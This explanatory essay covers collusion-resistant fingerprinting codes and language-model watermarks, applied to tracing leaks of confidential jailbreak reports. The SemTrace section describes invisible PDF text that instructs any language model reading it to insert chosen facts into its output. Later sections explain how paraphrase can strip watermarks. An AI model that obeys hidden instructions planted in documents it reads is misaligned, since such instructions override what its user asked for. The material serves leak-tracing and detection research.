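Fingerprinting codes make it very unlikely that colluders will do what D and E did and produce an innocent recipient's codeword. They use many more marks than the museum notice, and their codewords are chosen so that a mixed copy still resembles the copies it came from. For six recipients, about 100 marks are enough to identify at least one of two colluders with a false accusation rate below 0.1%. Identifying at least one of three colluders takes roughly 300 marks, and one of five takes roughly 900, compared with 13 for a single leaker who copies the text unchanged.

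### From pirate decoders to marked documents

Benny Chor, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor introduced traitor tracing in 1994, with pirated pay-television decoders as the main example. The broadcaster splits the key to a programme into pieces and encrypts each piece several times, with a different key each time. Each subscriber's decoder holds one of the keys for each piece, which is enough to decrypt the programme, and each subscriber gets a different combination. If a subscriber copies these keys into pirate decoders, the broadcaster can buy one, examine its keys and work out whose they were.

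Each piece corresponds to a mark in a document, and its alternative keys correspond to versions of that mark. Subscribers can collude by building a decoder with some keys from each of their sets, but every key must come from one of those sets because an invented key wouldn't decrypt anything. Documents lack this protection because anyone can rewrite a sentence.

According to *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* (Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, 2006), a later version of the scheme can identify a colluder with no risk of error. But to resist *c* colluders it needs 2*c*² versions of every mark, or eight for two colluders and 50 for five. Even two interchangeable wordings for a phrase are hard to find, so a code for text should need only two.

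### The marking assumption

Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed the first codes for documents that can resist any chosen number of colluders. They relied on the marking assumption. If all the colluders have the same version of a mark, the leaked copy must have that version too. Where their versions differ, the colluders can use either one.

Peikert, shelat and Smith, in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting*, also let colluders erase a mark where their copies differ, for instance by deleting the sentence. Erasing a mark that has only two versions doesn't help them because, as Škorić and colleagues point out, the distributor can treat the erased mark as a 0, which the colluders could have chosen anyway.

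The colluders also must not know the innocent recipients' codewords or any secret numbers the distributor used to generate them. Tesla's general counsel undermined this condition when he forwarded his own copy to the whole staff.

The marking assumption is realistic if colluders paste together passages from their copies, but it fails if they also reword passages that are identical in all their copies. *An improvement of discrete Tardos fingerprinting codes*, by Nuida, Fujitsu and colleagues, allows for a few such changes. In one example, a code for a million recipients needs 253 marks to catch two colluders, or 273 if the colluders can also change about 0.5% of the marks in places where their copies agree. A thorough paraphrase could change far more of these marks.

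### Why no code can be certain

A small example shows why some risk of error is unavoidable. Suppose three recipients have these codewords:

| Recipient | Codeword |
|---|---|
| A | 100 |
| B | 010 |
| C | 001 |

A copy leaks with the codeword 000. A and B could have made it, because both have a 0 at the third mark and at each of the first two marks one of them has a 0. A and C, or B and C, could have made it in the same way.

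The colluders may have been A and B, A and C, or B and C. No recipient belongs to all three pairs, so the distributor could be wrong whichever one it accuses.

Longer codewords don't remove the problem. Among any three recipients, any two can produce a copy that has the majority's version at every mark. Where the two agree, their version is the majority's, and where they differ, one of them has the majority's version. The distributor therefore can't tell from this copy which two recipients produced it.

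But the colluders don't know the third recipient's codeword, so they can only guess which version the majority has. With 100 random marks, two colluders' copies will differ in about 50 places. If they choose a version at random in each place, their chance of producing the ambiguous copy is about 1 in 2⁵⁰. A good code can therefore make a misleading copy extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

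### Boneh and Shaw's staircase

Boneh and Shaw's basic code arranges the marks in blocks. With six recipients there are five blocks, and each recipient has the same version throughout a block:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
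| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distributor scatters the marks from all five blocks through the document in a secret random order. Recipients can tell which block a mark belongs to only by comparing their copies.

Suppose C and E collude. They both have 0 in blocks 1 and 2 and 1 in block 5, so the leaked copy must have the same. Their copies differ in blocks 3 and 4, but C always has 1 there and E always has 0, so they can't tell which marks belong to which block without D's copy. If they choose at random, about half the marks in each of these two blocks will be 1.

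The distributor counts the 1s in each block and looks for jumps. Here the share of 1s is 0%, 0%, about 50%, about 50% and 100%. Only C's copy has different values in blocks 2 and 3, so the first jump points to C. The second jump, between blocks 4 and 5, points to E. There is no large jump between blocks 3 and 4, so nothing points to D.

A and F are easier to catch. Only A has any 1s in block 1, so a single 1 there proves that A took part. Likewise, a single 0 in block 5 proves that F took part. If block 1 has no 1s and block 5 has no 0s, the share of 1s rises from 0% to 100% in four steps, so at least one step must be a rise of 25 percentage points or more. If the blocks are large enough, a rise that big is very unlikely to happen by chance.

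According to Peikert and colleagues, each block needs 2*c*² ln(2*c*/ε) marks to protect *c* + 1 recipients, where ε is the permitted chance of error. For six recipients and a 0.1% chance of error, each block needs 461 marks, for a total of 2,305 across five blocks. These marks work against two to five colluders. Peikert and colleagues also proved that the length of this kind of code must grow with roughly the cube of the number of colluders, so a much shorter code would need a different design.

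### Tardos's random code

Gábor Tardos published such a design in 2003. It has four steps:

1. For each mark, the distributor draws a secret number *p* between 0 and 1, called the bias. Tardos's formula favours extreme values, so about 40% of the biases are below 0.1 or above 0.9.
2. At that mark, each recipient gets version 1 with probability *p* and version 0 otherwise. If *p* is 0.1, about one recipient in ten gets version 1.
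3. When a copy leaks, the distributor compares it with every recipient's codeword and scores each mark.
4. The distributor adds up each recipient's points and accuses anyone whose total is above a threshold.

Tardos scored only the marks where the leaked copy had version 1. *Symmetric Tardos fingerprinting codes for arbitrary alphabet sizes* (Škorić, Katzenbeisser and Celik, 2007) introduced a scoring rule that uses every mark. A recipient who had probability *q* of getting their version of a mark gains √((1 − *q*)/*q*) points if the leaked copy has the same version and loses the same number if it doesn't. Sharing a rare version with the leaked copy is much stronger evidence than sharing a common one, so a match adds 3 points if only 10% of recipients would get that version, but a third of a point if 90% would.

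An innocent recipient's score averages zero. Suppose the leaked copy has the 10% version of a mark. An innocent recipient has a 10% chance of having that version and gaining 3 points, and a 90% chance of having the other and losing a third of a point. The average is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. If the leaked copy has the common version, the signs reverse and the average is still zero. The colluders can't change this, because they chose the leaked version without knowing which version the innocent recipient had. After *m* marks, an innocent recipient's score has a standard deviation of √*m*, so it will usually be within a few multiples of √*m* of zero.

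The colluders do worse because the leaked copy has to match their copies at the marks on which they all agree, so they all gain points there. *Dynamic Tardos Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Laarhoven, Doumen and colleagues, 2011) reports that a coalition's combined score rises by about 2/π, or 0.64 points, per mark. This rate depends only slightly on the coalition's size or strategy.

So the average colluder has about 0.64*m*/*c* points after *m* marks. This score grows in proportion to *m*, while the spread of innocent scores grows only with √*m*, so enough marks will separate the average colluder from the innocent recipients. Doubling the number of colluders halves their average score, so the distributor needs four times as many marks to restore the same separation.

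### Why the biases vary

Tossing a fair coin for every mark, as in the 13-mark scheme for a single leaker, is simpler and also works against two colluders, but three can defeat it completely. Wherever their copies differ, one colluder has a version that the other two lack. If they always use that version, each colluder matches the leaked copy on the quarter of marks where all three agree and on another quarter where only that colluder has the version used. Each therefore matches half the marks, the same as an innocent recipient would by chance.

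Varying the biases prevents this. Using the odd one out lowers the colluders' combined score at a mark with a bias of 0.5, but usually raises it at a mark with a bias of 0.1 or 0.9. At those marks the odd version is usually the rare one, and matching a rare version earns many points. The colluders can't see the biases, so they don't know which choice is safer.

Nuida and colleagues worked out the best biases for small coalitions. Against two colluders, every bias should be 0.5. Against three, half the marks should have a bias of about 0.21 and the other half about 0.79. The three colluders' combined score then rises by an average of 0.82 points per mark, whichever versions they choose.

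### How many marks six recipients need

Papers often give the length of the symmetric code as π²*c*² ln(*n*/ε), where *c* is the number of colluders, *n* is the number of recipients and ε is the false accusation rate. For two colluders among six recipients and a rate of 0.1%, that is 344 marks. An innocent recipient's score then has a standard deviation of about 18.5, while the average colluder scores about 110. If scores followed a normal distribution, each innocent recipient would have a 1 in 6,000 chance of exceeding a threshold near 67, which adds up to about 0.1% across all six.

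But the π² formula is proven only for large coalitions. A few marks with extreme biases can dominate a score, so the normal distribution may be a poor approximation for a short code. *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2011) proves that 23.79 can replace π² for any coalition of two or more, which raises the requirement to 828 marks. A code of 344 marks might still work, but the proof doesn't cover it.

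Codes built for small coalitions are much shorter. The table applies each published formula to six recipients and an error of 0.1%:

| Code | Two colluders | Three colluders | Five colluders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tardos's original | 3,600 | 8,100 | 22,500 |
| Boneh and Shaw's staircase | 2,305 | 2,305 | 2,305 |
| Symmetric, proven for any coalition | 828 | 1,863 | 5,175 |
| Symmetric, large-coalition formula | 344 | 773 | 2,147 |
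| Nuida and colleagues | 121 | 420 | 1,255 |

Tardos's original code was a breakthrough for systems with millions of users, but it is longer than the staircase here. Its advantage appears when there are far more recipients than colluders. *Short collusion-secure fingerprint codes against three pirates* (Nuida, 2010) is one of several papers on codes designed for exactly two or three colluders, so the code in the last row may not be the shortest possible.

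With the code from Nuida and colleagues, the distributor always accuses the recipient with the highest score, even if the leak came from the distributor's own staff or from more colluders than the distributor planned for. A distributor of jailbreak reports should instead set a threshold and accuse nobody if no score reaches it.

For two colluders, the distributor can calculate the chance of a false accusation directly instead of relying on a general proof. Suppose it sets each of 100 marks by a fair coin toss and accuses any recipient whose copy matches the leaked one in at least 69 places. An innocent recipient's copy matches in about 50 places on average. The chance that it matches in 69 or more is about 0.009%, so the chance of accusing any of six innocent recipients is below 0.06%.

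The two colluders' copies agree at about 50 marks, and the leaked copy must match both of them there. At every other mark it matches one colluder or the other, so at least one of them gets half or more of those matches, for a total of about 75. Both colluders can stay below 69 matches only if their copies agree at 36 marks or fewer, which has a probability of 0.3%. So 100 marks are enough, whatever strategy the two use.

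A rougher calculation, based on the normal distribution and the biases from Nuida and colleagues, gives about 300 marks for three colluders and 900 for five, allowing a 1% chance of identifying none of them. These estimates are lower than the published figures because a general proof has to include a safety margin.

The length of the code depends much less on the number of recipients than on the number of colluders. Expanding the group from six recipients to 60 would increase ln(*n*/ε) from 8.7 to 11, so the code would need only about a quarter more marks. Adding the clearinghouses and government recipients that some people propose would therefore lengthen the code only slightly, unless it also made larger coalitions likely.

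The distributor has to decide in advance how many colluders to plan for. Fair coins are the most efficient choice against two colluders but useless against three who know how to defeat them. Biases of 0.21 and 0.79 are a reasonable compromise. By the same rough calculation, catching two colluders would then take about 150 marks instead of 90, but 300 marks would also catch three.

Codes of these lengths are easier to fit in a film than in a short document. Škorić and colleagues cite a typical rate of seven marks per minute of video, so 43 minutes of film could hold 300 marks. It might be hard to fit 100 in a jailbreak report of a few pages.

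### How short a code could ever be

Better mathematics could shorten these codes, but only to a point. Peikert and colleagues studied a coalition that chooses each mark at random, with the probability of choosing version 1 rising gradually with the number of colluders who have it. Adding or removing one member then barely changes the leaked copy. If the code is too short, the distributor faces a larger version of the three-recipient problem, because it can't tell which of several overlapping coalitions made the copy, and any recipient it accuses may not have been involved.

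They used this attack to show that, for a broad class of codes, the number of marks must grow at least with the square of the number of colluders. Tardos extended the result to codes in general. According to *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (Laarhoven and de Weger, 2013), any code for a large coalition needs at least 2*c*² ln(*n*/ε) marks, and nobody had found a practical code that short. The best symmetric code used about 2.5 times as many. The formula gives 70 marks for two colluders among six recipients, but it isn't a strict minimum for such a small coalition.

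### Testing pairs instead of individuals

A distributor can extract more evidence from the same marks by scoring groups of recipients together. Meerwald and Furon (2011), in *Towards joint decoding of binary Tardos fingerprinting codes*, explain that this is more powerful in theory but usually impractical, because a large system has too many possible groups. They therefore narrowed the recipients to a short list of suspects before scoring groups. Six recipients form only 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, so a distributor could check them all.

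The marking assumption gives a simple test of whether two recipients could have made the leaked copy by themselves. If both have the same version of a mark and the leaked copy has the other version, they could not have. Suppose two colluders mix their copies evenly, using 100 fair-coin marks. A pair of one colluder and one innocent recipient will fail the test at about one mark in eight, so its chance of passing at all 100 is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 630,000.

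If the colluders take most of the text from one copy, several pairs may pass, but they will probably all include the colluder who supplied most of it. The distributor can then accuse that recipient without identifying the partner.

This test is more fragile than a score, because one misread mark could clear the guilty pair and a third colluder could cause every pair to fail. The test would probably work best as a check on the individual scores.

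### A similar code for language models

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to trace copies of a language model. In its scenario, a developer gives copies of its model to many companies, which offer it to the public. The developer trains each copy to give unusual answers to secret questions. If an unauthorised service appears, the developer can ask it these questions to find out whose copy it is running.

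Companies can collude by running their copies together and comparing the answers. Their service might then give the most common answer, the least common one, or refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. To resist this, Nasery and colleagues assign each secret question to a random subset of the copies. They assume that the service must give any answer that all the colluders' copies agree on, which is another form of the marking assumption.

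The tests covered coalitions of three among 2,048 copies, with each copy having a 24.3% chance of receiving each question. Detection was nearly perfect once there were more than about 2,000 questions in total, or roughly 500 per copy. This is because three colluders would share about 29 of 2,048 questions (1.4%), which they couldn't hide by refusing whenever their copies disagreed. An innocent company's copy would contain only about seven of those 29.

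The number of questions the researchers need for their guarantee grows exponentially with the size of the coalition, much faster than the number of marks in Tardos's code. They argue that this is acceptable because colluders who run five models must pay for five times as much computing. That argument doesn't apply to documents, since comparing five copies of a report costs almost nothing. A model also has room for far more marks than a report. The researchers put 24,576 question-and-answer pairs into one eight-billion-parameter model without much loss of performance.

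### Adding up evidence from several reports

A distributor that can fit only 25 marks into each report might still catch two colluders if they leak repeatedly. It would draw new codewords for every report and add up each recipient's score across the leaks. Four leaks would then be as useful as one document with 100 marks. If the distributor reused codewords, an innocent recipient who matched the first leak by chance might match the others too, so the later leaks would add much less evidence.

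This is close to dynamic tracing, which cryptographers developed for live broadcasts. In the version by Laarhoven and colleagues, the distributor updates every user's score after each mark and cuts off anyone who crosses the threshold. Checking after each mark gives an innocent user more chances to cross it, but they proved that this at most doubles the risk of cutting off an innocent user. In the 100-mark example, raising the requirement from 69 matches to 70 (a lead of 40 matches over mismatches) would more than offset that increase.

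Dynamic tracing can also catch a whole coalition. In a single leak, colluders can publish one member's copy unchanged, which exposes that member but leaves the others looking exactly like innocent recipients. A low score therefore never proves that a recipient wasn't involved. In a live broadcast, the remaining colluders have to use their own copies once the distributor cuts off the first member. Laarhoven and colleagues simulated 25 colluders among a million users who leaked one member's copy at a time. A one-off trace caught only one of them, but the dynamic scheme caught all 25 in under 95,000 marks.

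The scheme can also handle delayed leaks. The distributor can generate every codeword in advance, so it doesn't matter if the March report leaks after the April one has gone out. If the distributor has cut off a recipient in the meantime, it can ignore the marks that recipient had already received, but this requires a slightly longer code.

But pirate broadcasters have to keep broadcasting to stay in business, while someone who leaks a jailbreak may do it only once. The distributor also can't rely on repeated leaks for data, since each one could give attackers a dangerous technique. And the evidence builds up more slowly if the coalition changes. If A and B leak one report and A and C leak the next, A's score will keep rising, but B and C will each have only one leak counting against them.

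Running scores might be more useful against a single leaker who publishes short excerpts. Four excerpts with four marks each provide 16 marks, more than the 13 needed to trace one complete copy.

### What collusion between developers might look like

Two rival companies seem unlikely to agree to leak a report, because each would have to show the other its confidential copy, giving a competitor proof that it had broken the rules. Two employees who trust each other, such as former colleagues who now work for different developers, are a more plausible coalition.

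Copies could also be mixed without anyone intending to defeat the marks. Two developers might hire the same outside evaluator and each give it their copy of a report. If the evaluator combined the copies into one set of notes that then leaked, the result would look like collusion. The same could happen at a government agency that received the report from several companies.

An intruder who breaks into two developers' systems could combine their copies in the same ways as two colluders. Laarhoven and de Weger treat a person with several marked copies as several users, so the same mathematics applies. With 100 marks, the code would almost always identify at least one of the two companies, and if the intruder mixed the copies evenly, it would usually identify both. But a "colluder" here is only a recipient whose copy went into the leak, and both companies would be victims. If two companies have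 high scores, the distributor should therefore look for something they have in common, such as a contractor, a software supplier or signs of the same intruder.

One company might also receive two different copies of a report, one through the Frontier Model Forum and one from a clearinghouse, and an employee could compare them. The two distributors could avoid this by agreeing on one codeword for each company.

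The same problem arises if a distributor marks copies for individual teams to trace a leak within a company. Colleagues can compare copies much more easily than rivals. The distributor could reduce the risk by giving every team in a company the same main codeword, plus a few extra marks to tell the teams apart. If two teams compared their copies, they would find only the extra marks, and the main codeword would still identify the company.

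## What paraphrasing does to the marks

Collusion-resistant codes depend on the marking assumption, which holds that colluders who mix their copies can change a mark only where the copies differ. A single leaker who rewords the whole report breaks this assumption, because rewording can change any mark, even if the leaker doesn't know where it is. A longer code can compensate, but a 2,000-word report has room for only a few dozen marks chosen by hand, or a few hundred if a language model writes each copy. That should be enough to catch one leaker who rewords lightly, but not two colluders who reword heavily. Marks based on facts survive rewording much better, but they require the distributor to send each recipient a slightly different account of the jailbreak.

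### Erased and flipped marks

Suppose D, one of the six recipients of the museum notice, asks a language model to reword it and publishes the result:

The museum's lift will be out of service on Monday, probably until midday. Anyone who needs help with the stairs can ask at the front desk for a different route. The shop and the café will stay open.

D's codeword was 00011. The rewording erased the first mark, because "out of service" matches neither version of it. It flipped the second mark, because D's copy had "by noon" and the new text has "midday", which is version 1. The other three marks survived by luck. The distributor reads ?1011, which agrees with D's copy at three of the four readable marks, but also with C's copy at three.

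A longer code makes such ties unlikely. The leaker doesn't know the other recipients' codewords, so they can't deliberately reword the text to match any of them. If the distributor set the marks by tossing coins, an innocent recipient's copy will still match about half the readable marks. The threshold for an accusation will therefore protect innocent recipients as well as before, and rewording will mainly help the guilty recipient escape.

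The 100-mark code for two colluders has a threshold of 69 matches. A single leaker who flips a quarter of the marks will match in about 75 places, and the distributor will catch them 93% of the time. If the leaker flips 40%, the expected number of matches falls to 60 and the chance of being caught falls to 4%.

### How much longer the code has to be

Erasures are the milder problem because the distributor can see which marks are missing and ignore them. If rewording erases a fraction *d* of the marks, the code must be 1/(1 − *d*) times as long to leave the same number intact, or twice as long if half the marks are erased.

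Flips are worse because a flipped mark counts as evidence that the leaker is innocent. Suppose each match adds a point to a recipient's score and each mismatch removes one. With *m* marks, a leaker who copies the text unchanged scores *m*. An innocent recipient averages zero, with a standard deviation of √*m*, as in Tardos's code. If rewording flips a fraction *q* of the marks at random, the leaker's average drops to (1 − 2*q*)*m*, but innocent recipients' scores are as spread out as before. To restore the original separation, the distributor needs 1/(1 − 2*q*)² times as many marks.

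The table applies this to six recipients, with a false accusation rate of 0.1% and about a 99% chance of catching somebody:

| Marks flipped | Increase in length | Marks for two colluders | Marks for one leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 13 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 160 | 45 |
| 25% | 4 | 400 | 130 |
| 40% | 25 | 2,500 | 880 |

The last column rises faster than the formula predicts because the 13-mark scheme accuses a recipient only if every mark matches, so a single flipped mark would defeat it.

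A language model can also damage marks in a way that is hard to notice. If it always writes "by noon", whichever version it starts with, the mark still looks readable but no longer contains any information about whose copy leaked, and it will be wrong for about half the recipients. If this happens to a fraction *d* of the marks, the code must be 1/(1 − *d*)² times as long, which is four times as long if half the marks are lost this way. Before sending the report, a distributor could run its own copies through several popular models and replace any marks that don't survive.

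### What the published codes can tolerate

The erasure formula agrees with a result in Billet and Phan's *Efficient Traitor Tracing from Collusion Secure Codes*. They argued that any large enough subset of the marks in a Tardos code is itself a valid Tardos code, because the marks are independent and all built in the same way. A distributor can therefore lengthen the code and trace with the marks that survive. Billet and Phan later added a correction for large coalitions, which makes the code length grow slightly faster than the square of the number of colluders. Nuida (2009) reached the same growth rate in *Making Collusion-Secure Codes (More) Robust against Bit Erasure*, using a general method for making existing codes resistant to erasures.

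*The Blob* (Škorić and Michiels, 2020) gives a larger figure. If colluders erase a fraction ε of the marks on which their copies agree, the fingerprint must be longer by a factor of 1/(1 − ε)². Those marks are the most incriminating, so losing them is worse than losing the same number at random. If the leaker has only one copy, all of its marks fall into this category because there is no other copy to disagree with.

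Errors took longer to handle. *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) showed that Tardos's code can fail if colluders can corrupt a constant fraction of the marks, and gave a new code that tolerates errors in 1/75 of them (about 1.3%). *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) then proved that a close relative of Tardos's code can tolerate any error rate below one half.

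That proof covers colluders who choose the worst places for the errors, but it uses a much longer code. *A Strong Separation for Adversarially Robust ℓ₀ Estimation for Linear Sketches* (2024) gives a sufficient length that grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − 2*q*), rather than the square. At an error rate of 40%, that is 625 times the original length instead of 25. A leaker who can't see the marks can't target them, so the smaller figure is probably more realistic for ordinary paraphrasing. Skoric, Katzenbeisser and colleagues found in *Tardos fingerprinting codes in the combined digit model* that a "modest increase" in length was enough against signal-processing attacks, such as those on marked video, where extra marks are easy to fit.

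### How many marks fit in 2,000 words

If the distributor finds three or four marks by hand in each paragraph, a 2,000-word report with 15 to 20 paragraphs will hold 45 to 80 marks. That is enough to trace a single leaker who flips 10% of them, but not two colluders, even if they don't reword anything.

A language model can fit in more marks by choosing words that carry them as it writes. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) describes one of the most accurate methods. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, a secret key and the previous token determine how to split the model's vocabulary into two halves, labelled 0 and 1. The program then strongly favours the half that matches the next bit of the codeword. To read the codeword, an investigator with the key recreates the splits, notes which half each token came from, and looks for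 the closest entry in a secret codebook.

With a 24-bit message, enough for 16.8 million users, this method recovered the whole message from 99.8% of 200-token texts written by Llama 2 7B, while an earlier fast method recovered it from 30%. The new method still did well on most models when the texts were 127 tokens long. Its 127-bit codewords differ in at least 35 places, so it can correct up to 17 wrong bits, wherever they fall.

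English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so these results amount to 0.16 to 0.25 bits per word. A 2,000-word report could then hold 320 to 500 bits. If each bit served as one mark, that would be enough for two colluders (100 marks) or three (about 300), but not five (about 900).

This estimate is optimistic because the method spreads each message over a whole passage, so colluders who mixed sentences within a passage could scramble all 24 bits. Damage from paraphrase would also quickly eliminate the margin. Tracing two colluders who also flip a quarter of the marks would require 400.

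### Why technical text has less room

A watermark needs places where the writer could reasonably have chosen a different word. Entropy measures this freedom. It is high when many next words are plausible and near zero when only one is. *Invisible Entropy* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Python code "import numpy as", which "np" almost always follows. At such points, a watermarking program can either accept the expected word and lose the mark or force a different word and damage the text.

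Their tests on programming problems show both drawbacks. Without a watermark, the model solved 33.4% of one set of problems at the first attempt. With a standard watermark on every token, it solved 25.3%, and the detector recognised only 65% of the marked programs at a false positive rate below 5%. Marking only the less predictable tokens raised the success rate to 30.1% and detection to 79%. On a second set of problems, the same change improved the code but reduced detection from 72% to 54%.

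Better engineering can't remove this limit. In *Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that any detector must miss watermarked text at some minimum rate. Suppose a model would write a particular sentence 90% of the time, and the watermark may not change that probability. If the detector may raise false alarms in at most 0.1% of cases, their formula gives a miss rate of at least 89.9%. Allowing the watermark to distort the text more would lower this minimum.

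An exact prompt has only one acceptable wording, and commands, model names, error messages and quoted answers are almost as rigid. If such text makes up half of a 2,000-word report, the estimate of 320 to 500 bits falls to between 160 and 250, which is no longer enough for three colluders.

The choice of model also affects how often a message can be recovered. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, tend to be more certain of their next word. In the 127-token tests by Janas and colleagues, the most edit-resistant form of their method recovered every message from the basic Llama 3.2 3B, but only 62% from its instruction-tuned version.

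### Watermarks that survive some editing

The same researchers tested their watermark against edits to 10% of the tokens. After random words were inserted, the method recovered nearly 60% of the messages. Deleting words or lightly paraphrasing did less harm. They excluded heavy paraphrasing, partly because somebody with a capable model could generate a new text on the same subject instead. A leaker can't do that so easily, because the model has no information about the secret jailbreak. But the leaker can give it the report and ask for a thorough rewrite, which has much the same effect on the marks.

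Each mark depends on its own token and the one before it, so changing one token can destroy two marks. If a rewrite replaces half the tokens at random, about a quarter of the marks keep both tokens. The rest become random, so the code must be 16 times as long.

Unlike the operator of a chatbot with millions of users, a distributor of jailbreak reports can compare the leaked text with all six original copies and look for surviving phrases that appear in only one. This comparison still works when inserted words have pushed the marks out of position, but it won't help if the rewrite has left no distinctive phrases.

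*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that identifying one of *N* users takes at least about log *N*/*h* tokens, where *h* is the average entropy per token. The result applies to watermarks that don't change how often the model would write any given text. The investigator accuses a user only if the text fits that user's key and is so improbable that an innocent key would almost never fit it by chance. For six users and a 0.1% false accusation rate, an innocent key's chance of fitting must be below 1 in 6,000. That takes about 12.6 bits of entropy, which is why the simplest scheme for six recipients needs 13 marks.

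At one bit of entropy per token, 13 tokens would be enough. If every token were as predictable as "np" in the Python example, it would take roughly 200.

The proof also shows that a passage can be long enough to reveal a watermark but too short to identify the user. With six recipients, the difference between those two lengths should be small. The more serious limitation is that the method has to align the leaked text with the original token by token. Li and colleagues do not solve the problem of edited text, so their result applies only to a leaker who copies and pastes.

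### Watermarks with a collusion-resistant code built in

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) combines text watermarks with fingerprinting codes. The scheme starts with a simple watermark that shows only whether a text is marked. Each position in the code has two secret keys, one for 0 and one for 1. Each user has a codeword, and the model writes that user's text with the matching keys. An investigator tests a leaked text for every key, reads off the codeword and runs the code's tracing rule.

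There is a proof that if up to a chosen number of users combine and edit their texts, the investigator will almost certainly identify at least one of them and accuse no innocent user. The guarantee applies only if the final text contains close approximations of enough blocks, which are stretches of the original text with sufficient entropy. What counts as close depends on the underlying watermark. A lightly edited text may meet this condition, but a completely rewritten one probably won't.

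One surviving block is enough to detect the watermark, but tracing the leak takes many. A short excerpt of a jailbreak report could therefore prove that the text came through the confidential channel, and a longer one could identify the recipient.

The design needs too many blocks for a short report. Each block carries one randomly chosen position of the code, so some positions come up repeatedly before others appear at all. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, a 99% chance of filling all 100 positions requires about 920 blocks. A code with 200 positions, of which up to half can stay empty, needs about 190. In a 2,000-word report, that is still only ten or eleven words per block, which is probably too few to recognise a watermark reliably. Even this estimate is optimistic, because Cohen and colleagues warn that the length formula for codes that resist erasures hides "very large constants". The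 scheme seems better suited to a chatbot that writes many pages for each user.

### Marks carried by facts

A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so a mark in the meaning should survive it. *SEMTRACE* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on this principle, though its purpose was to detect whether somebody had used a language model to write a peer review of a confidential research paper.

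SemTrace works as follows:

1. A language model extracts short factual statements from the paper, each backed by an exact quotation. Other checks remove statements that are unsupported, repetitive or likely to influence the reviewer's opinion.
2. The system generates eight ordinary reviews to see which facts reviewers mention anyway. It prefers facts that rarely come up, since these are better evidence.
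3. It selects 24 facts and arranges them in 12 pairs. Both facts in a pair are true, and the system avoids pairs in which one implies the other.
4. A codeword of six 0s and six 1s picks one fact from each pair.
5. Invisible text on the last page of the PDF instructs any language model reading it to mention the 12 chosen facts at set places in its review, without changing its judgement of the paper.

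The detector is a small language model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. It compares each fact with every pair of neighbouring sentences in the review. If the evidence clearly favours one of two paired facts, the detector records a 0 or a 1. If it finds neither fact, strong evidence for both, or too little difference in the evidence, it records an erasure. A review needs at least eight readable marks to count, and its score is the number of matches minus the number of mismatches.

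The researchers tested reviews of papers from two machine-learning conferences, then had a language model paraphrase them. In one version, they gave the model a neutral request to reword the review. In the other, they added a warning that the text might contain an unknown watermark.

| Paraphrase | Conference | Average readable marks (of 12) | Marked reviews detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ICML 2023 | 10.8 | 100% |
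| None | ICLR 2024 | 10.8 | 98% |
| Neutral | ICML 2023 | 9.1 | 68% |
| Neutral | ICLR 2024 | 9.5 | 92% |
| With warning | ICML 2023 | 10.2 | 98% |
| With warning | ICLR 2024 | 10.6 | 94% |

Reviews written from the unmarked papers had fewer than 1.5 readable marks on average. Oddly, the warning made the paraphrase less harmful. Zhang and colleagues caution that an attacker who knew how the system worked might do much better.

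Paraphrasing erased marks but almost never flipped them, which is more encouraging than the detection rates. At least 98% of the marks still readable after paraphrasing were correct. In the worst test, paraphrasing erased about a sixth of the previously readable marks, a loss that a code one-fifth longer would offset. If it had flipped a sixth instead, the code would have had to be more than twice as long.

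These results don't show that SemTrace could trace a leaked report. SemTrace checks for one known codeword and doesn't distinguish between several recipients. The visible text of the paper is also the same in every copy. The marks appear only if a language model follows the hidden instruction, so a person could copy or summarise the paper without leaving a trace.

A distributor could adapt the principle by varying which true details each copy of the report includes. One recipient's copy might mention that the tests ran over two days, and another's that two engineers checked the results. A leaker could delete such a detail, but couldn't replace it with the alternative without seeing another copy.

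The main limit is again capacity. If nine of 12 marks survived, the chance that at least one of five innocent recipients matched all nine would be about 1%, ten times the rate allowed in the earlier calculations. A code for two colluders would need 100 pairs of facts. SemTrace's facts are 12 to 35 words long, so including one from each pair would take 1,200 to 3,500 words, and optional details would make up most or all of the report. Semantic marks are therefore a plausible defence against a single leaker who rewords the text, but not against collusion.

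### Whether a leaker can remove any watermark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) argues that strong watermarking of AI-generated content is impossible. An attacker makes a small random change to the text, keeps it if the quality is still good, and repeats. After enough steps, the text is close to a random choice from all texts of similar quality, so a detector that rarely flags unmarked text will rarely flag this one.

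The argument's two main premises are that the attacker can judge the quality of a text and can make random changes that often preserve that quality. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), which re-examines the theorem, spells out a technical condition that the proof also needs. The attacker must be able to get from any acceptable text to any other through a series of such changes, without passing through an unacceptable one.

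*Sandcastles in the Storm* also notes that the attack is less likely to succeed when the attacker demands better text. If the text must be at least as good as the model's median output, the chance of success falls to roughly half the maximum. Cohen and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns determined attackers with plenty of resources, and that a watermark can still be useful if it makes misuse significantly harder. That seems right for careless leakers, but a recipient who deliberately leaks a jailbreak may well have access to a capable language model and a few hours to use it.

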